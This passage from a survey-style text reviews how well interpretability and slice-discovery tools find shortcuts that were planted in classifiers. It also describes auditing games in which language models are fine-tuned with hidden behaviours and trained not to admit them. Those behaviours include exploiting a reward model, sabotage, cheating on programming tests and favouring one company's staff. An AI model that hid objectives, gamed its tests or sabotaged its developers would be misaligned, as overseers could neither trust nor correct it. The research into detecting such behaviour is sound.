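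Discovery rates on real data have a related problem, because a tool may divide the failures differently from the reference slices. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, note that slices can split or merge, so recall depends on the rules for matching them. They say this is why earlier work mainly reports precision among the top-ranked examples.

A planted slice can also differ from the group of images on which the model actually fails. Plumb and colleagues point out that even if a model does worse on the slice as a whole, a smaller group within it may be causing the drop. They found a possible natural example in an ImageNet classifier that seemed to need a person in the picture to recognise a tench, a kind of fish. On new photographs from Google Images, the classifier was right on all 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 underwater. The numbers are small, but they suggest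 that the problem is underwater photographs, not the absence of people.

Plumb and colleagues propose checking any reported group by measuring the model's accuracy on new images that fit a person's description of the group. This would show how many of the descriptions are false, without a list of the true failure slices. It would not give a discovery rate, because the number of slices the tool missed would still be unknown.

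## Controlled tests with planted shortcuts and explanations

A planted slice tests whether a tool can find the inputs a model gets wrong, while a planted shortcut tests whether it can find what the model relies on, including on inputs the model gets right. Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known test with planted shortcuts. They tested explanations of trained models and concluded that these can't reliably reveal a shortcut the user doesn't already suspect, though later experiments complicate that conclusion.

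### A tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: assigning X-rays of children's hands to five stages of development, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty class.

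A model may ignore a planted signal, so they defined a *spurious score* to check. They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the marked class j, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction changed to j:

spurious score = P(f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older children changes 180 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Models between the two cut-offs counted as neither, so the experiment covers only near-total reliance. Partial reliance is presumably harder to detect.

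### Heatmaps with and without the tag

They tested four attribution methods. The first is the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it computes the gradient backward through the network.

To score the heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

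- Known signal: the faulty model's heatmap for a tagged image against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high value means the heatmap shows the fault to someone who looks at a tagged image.
- Cause for concern: the faulty model's heatmap for a clean image against the sound model's heatmap for the same image. A high value is bad, because a user with only clean images would see nothing odd.
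- False alarm: the sound model's heatmap for a tagged image against the faulty model's. A high value is again bad, because the sound model then seems to use the tag too. A variant compares the sound model's heatmap with the ideal one.

The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
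| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient heatmaps matched the ideal tag heatmap slightly better than the faulty model's did (0.76 against 0.71), so a viewer could not tell from a bright tag in one of them which kind of model had produced it.

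Guided backpropagation scored highest on every measure, including those where a high score is bad. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that changing a network's upper layers has little effect on the output of methods of this type, which would make their heatmaps look similar for any model.

The blur was much harder to find. Even with blurred images, the known-signal score was at most 0.21 on hand X-rays and at most 0.35 on any task.

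Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend heatmaps only for confirming a visible signal that the user already suspects. The user has to pick images that contain the signal and compute the heatmap for the class it indicates.

### Concept activation

Heatmaps show locations, whereas concept activation measures how a named idea affects a class. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the standard version, TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, such as hospital tags, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer of the target model. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, stands for the concept. For an image x of class k, the model's sensitivity to the concept is

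S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v,

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h_k computes the score for class k from them. S(x) is positive if moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is so.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one X-ray is (2, −1). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive. If 90 of 100 pre-puberty X-rays give a positive value, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign matters, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image can score as high as one with a large effect. Any set of images produces some direction, even a meaningless one, so the method repeats the calculation with many random sets and tests whether the scores consistently differ from 0.5.

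For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues used six clinical concepts that a radiologist would check, such as particular finger joints and the wrist. They also collected examples of the planted signals. TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when those were among the concepts tested, but it struggled with the blur even when it was included. TCAV was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

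A statistical test on the clinical concepts alone found no significant difference in scores between faulty and sound models. This gives an auditor no reason to suspect a tag, though it doesn't prove the scores were the same.

An extension called ACE is meant to work without a suspected shortcut by cutting images into segments and using them as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues checked it, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

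### Influence ranking

Influence ranking uses the same kind of estimate as InfEmbed, but lists the training images that most influenced one prediction instead of clustering mistakes. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the original. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

When the test image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for faulty models than for sound ones. This held for all three signals, including the blur. But the user has to choose a test image with the signal and then notice what the top-ranked images share.

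A common check on such rankings measures the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class, because a good model should supposedly learn about pre-puberty hands from other pre-puberty hands. This share rose in the faulty models, so the check made them look more trustworthy and could mislead the user.

Bacha and George's newer method, which traces predictions to regions of training images, has also been tested mainly on images containing a known shortcut. They added a patch to some of the photographs in a small training set of dogs, ships and cars, then explained predictions for ship photographs with the same patch added. As the patch became more common in training, more of the most important pixels fell inside it.

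### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also gave the explanations to 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants saw the output of a dog-breed classifier with SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but did not warn the other, "blinded" group. The table gives the median ratings.

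| Explanation | Blinded: sound model | Blinded: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the explanations led blinded participants to reject the faulty model. Among warned participants, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV labels each score with the name of a concept, which may have made it easier for participants to connect the warning with the evidence. The warning alone did not help, since warned participants without explanations rated the faulty model above the sound one.

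The medians are slightly more encouraging than the conclusion Adebayo and colleagues draw from them. Blinded participants who saw any of the three explanations gave the faulty model a median rating one point lower than those who saw none, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. With influence ranking, the sound model's rating was also a point lower, so those participants may just have become more cautious. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, only the faulty model's rating dropped, so those participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong, but not enough to advise against using the model.

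### Were the clean heatmaps really alike?

Across the three tasks, heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had cause-for-concern scores between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag. Nearly all of these scores count as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The faulty and sound models therefore produced different heatmaps for the same clean images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that clean images reveal nothing about the fault.

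There are two ways to reconcile them. One is that the differences have nothing to do with the tag. Two sound networks trained from different random starting points may also produce heatmaps that differ this much. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind but do not report how similar the sound ones were to each other, so there is no baseline for 0.32. The other is that the tag did leave a trace, but one that people could not recognise. A user normally has a single model and no sound twin to compare it with. (The balanced model in OSCAR, by Achara and colleagues, is such a twin, but only for a named attribute.)

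Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found evidence for the second possibility by replacing the user with a trained classifier. They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and planted a small square, a stripe, or noise that covered the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models. They then trained the classifier to distinguish faulty models from sound ones by their explanations, using 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

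The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it found nothing useful in the explanations. The reasoning behind it comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D_JS,

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. The table shows the results for the square. The right-hand column for each collection is the hardest case, clean images from classes that the square never marked.

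| Explanation | dSprites: all images | dSprites: clean, unmarked classes | 3dshapes: all images | 3dshapes: clean, unmarked classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Influential examples | 88.7% | 86.0% | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| Concept extraction | 71.5% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 56.2% |

On 3dshapes, integrated gradients identified the faulty model every time, even on images unrelated to the square. Heatmaps also identified models that relied on noise, which has no location, in 98.7% of cases. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the clean heatmaps that a person might use to identify a faulty model.

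They also tested the 2022 measures on made-up explanations. The known-signal score barely distinguished perfect heatmaps (1.000) from pure noise (0.965). The classifier's accuracy was 82.3% on the perfect heatmaps and 51.2% on the noise. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated an SSIM close to zero for two random images, so the two teams probably scaled their heatmaps differently. In that case, labels such as "weak" and "moderate" mean little outside the experiment they came from, and the 0.32 to 0.42 range is weaker evidence either way.

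The reply doesn't give an auditor a working detector. Its classifier learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound. All were trained for one task, and the faulty ones relied on the same kind of signal as those in the test. The classifier wasn't given the location of the square, but its training set included many models that used one. An engineer with a single knee model and no suspicion of tags has no comparable training data.

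*Hide and Seek* (2026) looks for signs of a shortcut by measuring how much a model relies on legitimate concepts. Its test plants a shortcut at 11 rates, from 0% to 100% of images. The more the models preferred the shortcut, the weaker their attributions to legitimate concepts became, with a correlation of 0.85 on celebrity portraits and 0.82 on everyday scenes. An auditor could look for weak attributions to these concepts without knowing the shortcut, but would need to know how strong the attributions should be.

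### An empty corner

In one small experiment, a planted shortcut did lower accuracy on clean images, probably by enough for a person to notice. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written with an AI model, trained a network to tell cats from cars using 300 small photographs of each. A second network trained on the same photographs, but with a white 5 × 5 marker in the top left corner of every car photograph. The second network's test accuracy was 63.0% without the marker and 98.0% with it. The first network scored 86.5% without the marker and 83.5% with it.

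Birchfield then checked how often the brightest point of each heatmap fell inside the marker's 25 pixels, about 2.4% of the picture. The heatmaps came from two methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps in a late layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part.

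| Network | Test images | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

On clean images, Grad-CAM pointed to the empty corner 92% of the time. Anyone looking through these heatmaps would repeatedly see the same blank patch highlighted and have good reason to ask why. Birchfield suggests that Grad-CAM does better than the gradient because averaging over a whole map smooths out noise in single pixels.

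This result seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, but they did not test Grad-CAM, and the difference in tasks may matter. With only two classes, a missing marker means "cat", so the network has to use the corner of every picture. In the hand X-rays, a missing tag rules out only one of five classes, and the network still has to use the bones to choose among the other four.

The experiment also lacks a control. Birchfield checked the first network only on marked images, and so did not measure how often a sound network's heatmap peaks in that corner when it is empty. The rate is probably low, since it was 0% on marked images, but the result comes from one pair of networks on one easy task.

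### Planted words in text classifiers

The details of an attribution method can matter as much as the choice of method. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, showed this with text classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. They added artificial words to copies of some training examples and set the labels to match, which made each dataset 20% larger. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

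- a single word that gives away the label
- a word that gives away the label only if a second word is also present
- two words whose order gives away the label.

To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers tested it on examples that all contained the planted words. Models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted words must therefore be the most important ones in those examples, and a faithful explanation should rank them first.

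The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted, for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. Precision is based on the top-ranked word for the first kind of shortcut and the top two for the others. Each range covers three datasets.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
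| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradient but reduce it to a score differently. A word's embedding is a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which can be reduced to one score by taking its average or its Euclidean length. For the gradient (3, −3, 1, −1), the average is 0 because the positive and negative entries cancel, but the length is √20, or about 4.5. For BERT, using the length is nearly perfect, while using the average works poorly. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which had used the average, found single planted words only 12–13% of the time.

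No method was best for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but did badly on BERT. LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output, was good at finding single-word shortcuts in both but weaker on word pairs. An auditor who validates a method on an easy shortcut in one model can't assume it will work on a harder shortcut or a different model.

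These results are better than those for heatmaps, but the test is also easier. Every example contained the planted words, so the test is comparable to Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal measure and includes nothing like their clean images. Bastings and colleagues also chose shortcuts that highlighting can show. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

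A shortcut may also make explanations less faithful in general. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) measures how much explanations justify a model's output after the fact instead of reflecting how the input led to it. This tendency grew in tests on tables, images and text when the researchers planted a spurious feature, and the increase for tables was more than 10%.

### SpRAy with ten images in a group

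SpRAy had found the horse tag and the aeroplane padding by clustering heatmaps from large collections of photographs. Delzer and Bender tested it with much less data. Each of their datasets had 1,000 training and validation images, except for the follicle images, which they used as they were. In the "symmetric" version, the cue matched the label in 98% of both classes, which left two groups of only 10 images each where it did not. In the "asymmetric" version, only one class was unbalanced, so there was one such group.

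They used SpRAy to label every image by its cue and compared the labels with the true cues. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group in each dataset, meaning the share of images SpRAy put in that group whose cue label was correct.

| Task | Cue | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0% | No usable labels |
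| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast of the hospital | Usable for one class only | 64.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Maturity of follicles (natural cue) | Size | 63.4% | — |

The 20% comes from a group of 30 portraits. SpRAy put 6 of the 10 unusual images of people who weren't smiling in this group, along with 24 ordinary ones. Someone looking through the group would have trouble seeing what the 6 had in common.

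Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. To get these results, Delzer and Bender drew most of the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They had to try many settings, and clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to good clusters. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced their results.

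The test is stricter than discovery requires in one respect, because a person can discover a shortcut by noticing one odd cluster, without labelling every image correctly. SpRAy produced some odd clusters that Delzer and Bender had not planned for. In the tissue images it grouped samples with a black bar across part of the picture, which occurred only in the healthy class, and in the portraits it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat these clusters as distractions from the planted cue, but suspect that both features were correlated with the labels in their small samples. The models may have used these features too, but the researchers could not check because neither feature was labelled.

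## Controlled tests with planted behaviours in language models

A language model writes free text, so it can have many more kinds of faulty behaviour than a classifier, which only chooses a label. Researchers use auditing games to test whether auditors can find such behaviours. One team trains a hidden behaviour, or "quirk", into a language model. Another team, or an AI agent like those that examine vision models, then tries to identify it.

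Some quirks closely resemble shortcuts. For example, in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. The feedback depends on the person's employer, which is as irrelevant to the quality of their work as a hospital tag is to the age of a hand. Other quirks, such as flattering every user, don't depend on a cue.

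A model picks up a shortcut during ordinary training, but a quirk usually comes from narrow fine-tuning, which is extra training on data largely about the quirk. The game's designers sometimes also train the model not to admit the quirk, while a classifier that relies on chest drains has had no such training. Narrow fine-tuning may make a quirk easier to find than a natural shortcut, and training the model not to admit the quirk makes it harder to find, so success rates in these games don't carry over directly to shortcuts.

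### A model that exploits its scorer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers but can favour features that don't improve them. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit such flaws and to keep this objective secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), one of the techniques used was to inspect which sparse autoencoder features were active.

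Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game. They could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, often because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The training-data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. Anthropic used this game to develop the agents, so these results may overstate their ability.

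In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. Agents that could read these descriptions found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without them. They could succeed without the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so the researchers look for recurring themes. A description of activations from a text about a dynasty might include a king the text doesn't mention.

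None of these results shows how often an auditor would wrongly flag a benign model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither benign model. This test was easier because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their behaviour. Five models are also too few to estimate an error rate.

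### AuditBench

To compare tools across many planted behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. They taught each behaviour to some models through conversations that demonstrate it and to others through 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. Before this step, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%.

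The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any guess was correct. Wrong guesses were not penalised, so the score resembles a discovery rate with no limit on false discoveries. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

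| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the target model's answer and letting it continue. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion gives it plain text to continue outside any conversation. These methods helped only when a second model wrote varied prompts in batches of up to 100. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

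Tools that read or alter the target's activations did less well. On document-trained models with the weaker training not to admit their behaviour, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

Much of text completion's success came from how the researchers planted the behaviours. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, but its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own quirk can reproduce them when asked to continue a text, but natural shortcuts don't come with such documents. The demonstration-trained models are therefore probably the better guide to how well the tools would find natural shortcuts. In the hardest group of these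 models, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points.

Individual tools made a large difference to how often the agent found some quirks. When it could sample user messages in batches from the models with the weaker training, the agent found the special treatment of Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The target generated messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the target treated people from different companies. The agent rarely found this quirk through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to mention Anthropic.

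Useful evidence did not always lead the investigating agent to the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made some models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A person examining a slice or a heatmap can also miss a fault despite useful evidence, or pursue one that doesn't exist.

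### The same quirk, trained in different ways

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows why planted quirks may be unrealistically easy to find. The researchers ran 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it produce text similar to its fine-tuning data. For example, one model had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about "cozy cat coffee".

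An agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good as chat-only agents at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The quirk left a trace even when the model processed unrelated text. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, and found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace.

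Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters when the quirk stays the same. They planted three harmless quirks in models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a quirk might be easier to find simply because it appeared more often.

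One tool Szablewski and colleagues used was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average, but the figure was only 16.3% for new models trained on the quirky models' answers. They suggest that these new models pick up the quirk from ordinary-looking answers that lack the odd style of the original fine-tuning data.

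The most realistic method worked the quirk into the preference data that the developers of one model, OLMo, had used in its regular training, and it often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data hid the quirk less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

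No ranking of training methods held across all the quirks, tools and base models. A tool that finds one planted quirk may therefore fail on the same quirk in another model, even if both models show it equally often. The models were small and the quirks were simple, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviours from models' answers to real users instead of planting them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs were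 renamed "a" and "b". Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The CHIVE system finds such cases automatically. An agent reads 30 answers to each prompt, picks out an unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to see which edits change how often the behaviour occurs. The principle is the same as for UNMASK's edits to text, but the agent needs no list of labels. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model.

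Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test explanations, since a good explanation should help someone predict how the model will answer a changed question. They showed a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear-cut, they used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. Tools of all three kinds had helped in earlier auditing games.

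| Information available to the predictor | AUROC on 1,294 edits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| With natural-language descriptions of activations | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. GPT-5.5 did not benefit from them either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of the three. The tools' outputs often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The natural-language descriptions included the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

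Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. A planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as cats in a joke about physics, so an auditor can look for whatever doesn't belong. The names "max" and "min" do belong in the conversation, so the auditor has to work out that they caused the error. A chest drain likewise belongs in an X-ray. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that success with planted quirks will transfer to shortcuts.

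The test is limited evidence about discovery because the predictor was given a suspected cause and only had to judge it, whereas an auditor also has to think of one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that thinking of causes is the easier part. They took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with activation descriptions, and gave older Claude models a summary of each behaviour without the cause. The models named the reported cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But they were told about the odd behaviour, and when a shortcut is unknown, often nobody has noticed the behaviour it produces.

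### Scores that don't depend on the explanation

Sparse autoencoder features usually come with a short description written by a language model. A common way to check a description is to show a second language model text snippets with certain words marked, and ask whether the marked words fit the description. The answer should be yes for snippets where the feature is active and no for the others.

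Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a shortcut in this test. In stored results for 500 features of the language model GPT-2, the "no" snippets averaged 3.6 marks and the "yes" snippets 1.9. The program that built the test marked only the most active words in "yes" snippets, but based the number of marks in "no" snippets on all the active words. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the "no" snippets, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of snippet) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A rule that wasn't given this number in advance still scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

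The language models don't seem to have used this cue. When Chen rebuilt the snippets so that the marks no longer predicted the answer, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. In the terms Neuhaus and colleagues use for image features, the number of marks was correlated with the answer, but Llama had not picked it up. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 points less likely to accept a "yes" snippet if its central word was unmarked, so it may have used a related cue.

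A high score on such a test is not in itself evidence that a description is accurate, though Chen did not show that any published ranking of features or autoencoders is wrong. A simple control is to repeat the test with descriptions shuffled between features. In one such comparison, a model predicted where a feature would be active in new snippets cut at random positions. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the feature's actual activity when it was given the right description, and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one.

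## User studies: whether people draw correct conclusions from slices

Slice discovery tools such as Domino and PlaneSpot return groups of images. Before acting on a group, a person has to work out what its images share and conclude that the model does badly on such images in general. Suppose a developer infers from a group of dashcam photographs that a detector misses stop signs in snow. The developer might collect more snowy photographs or delay the launch in cold regions. If the detector in fact detects stop signs well in snow, that effort is wasted, and retraining on the extra photographs may make it worse at something else.

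Benchmarks with planted slices don't test whether people draw correct conclusions from slices, because they compare each group with a known answer. In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people had to interpret explanations, but they rated a whole model and did not have to say where it fails. Johnson and colleagues tested the conclusions people draw in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, a controlled study of the claims people make after looking at slices.

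### Fifteen people and sixty groups of photographs

Johnson and colleagues trained a small network to recognise objects in COCO photographs without planting any faults, so all its errors were natural. For each of five objects (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they prepared four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of photographs in which the network had missed the object. The random samples represented what a developer would see by looking through the mistakes without a tool.

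The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each group. For each group, participants first looked at 40 random photographs of the object, then at 20 from the group, with the network's errors outlined in red. They wrote a description that fitted as many of the 20 as possible and marked the ones it fitted. In a pilot study, people had often combined two ideas in one description, such as silhouetted giraffes or giraffes with a striped animal, so the instructions asked for a single concept.

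This gave 180 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if

accuracy on the object in general − accuracy on photographs that fit the description > 0.20.

The photographs weren't labelled by description, so the researchers used CLIP to rank them by similarity to the participant's words. Following written rules, they kept up to 40 matching photographs from the top 80. For example, a photograph counted as "people feeding a giraffe" only if it showed a person, and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. The researchers chose the photographs without knowing which method had produced the group or how often the network was wrong on the photographs. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses and left out the other 44.

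CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views first, which makes the comparison difficult. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main analysis used those 100 photographs as the standard, so that both sides had a similar bias. If the network is right on 50% of the retrieved photographs of broccoli on pizza, the gap is 38 points by that standard and the hypothesis is correct, but the gap is only 8 points against the whole class.

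### How often the claims were true

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, main analysis | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with the whole class | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct, other retrieval method | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

The retrieval method in the third row searched for photographs closer to the description than to the plain name of the object. It found more matching photographs, but they were harder for the network. The order of the three conditions is the same in every analysis, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

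In the main analysis, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant, and it remained so when Johnson and colleagues varied the required gap from 10 to 40 points. The published standard errors treat every hypothesis as independent, but three people described each group and each person wrote 12 descriptions, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. Some individual verdicts are probably wrong too, because with only 15 photographs and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points.

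Domino also did better than PlaneSpot, although PlaneSpot did better in the planted-slice test on COCO. Neither difference is clear-cut, but a tool's discovery rate may not be a good measure of how much it helps people. Even when shown random errors, people formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time, perhaps because they can guess some common difficulties, such as partly hidden objects, from almost any set of mistakes.

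### Coherence does not imply correctness

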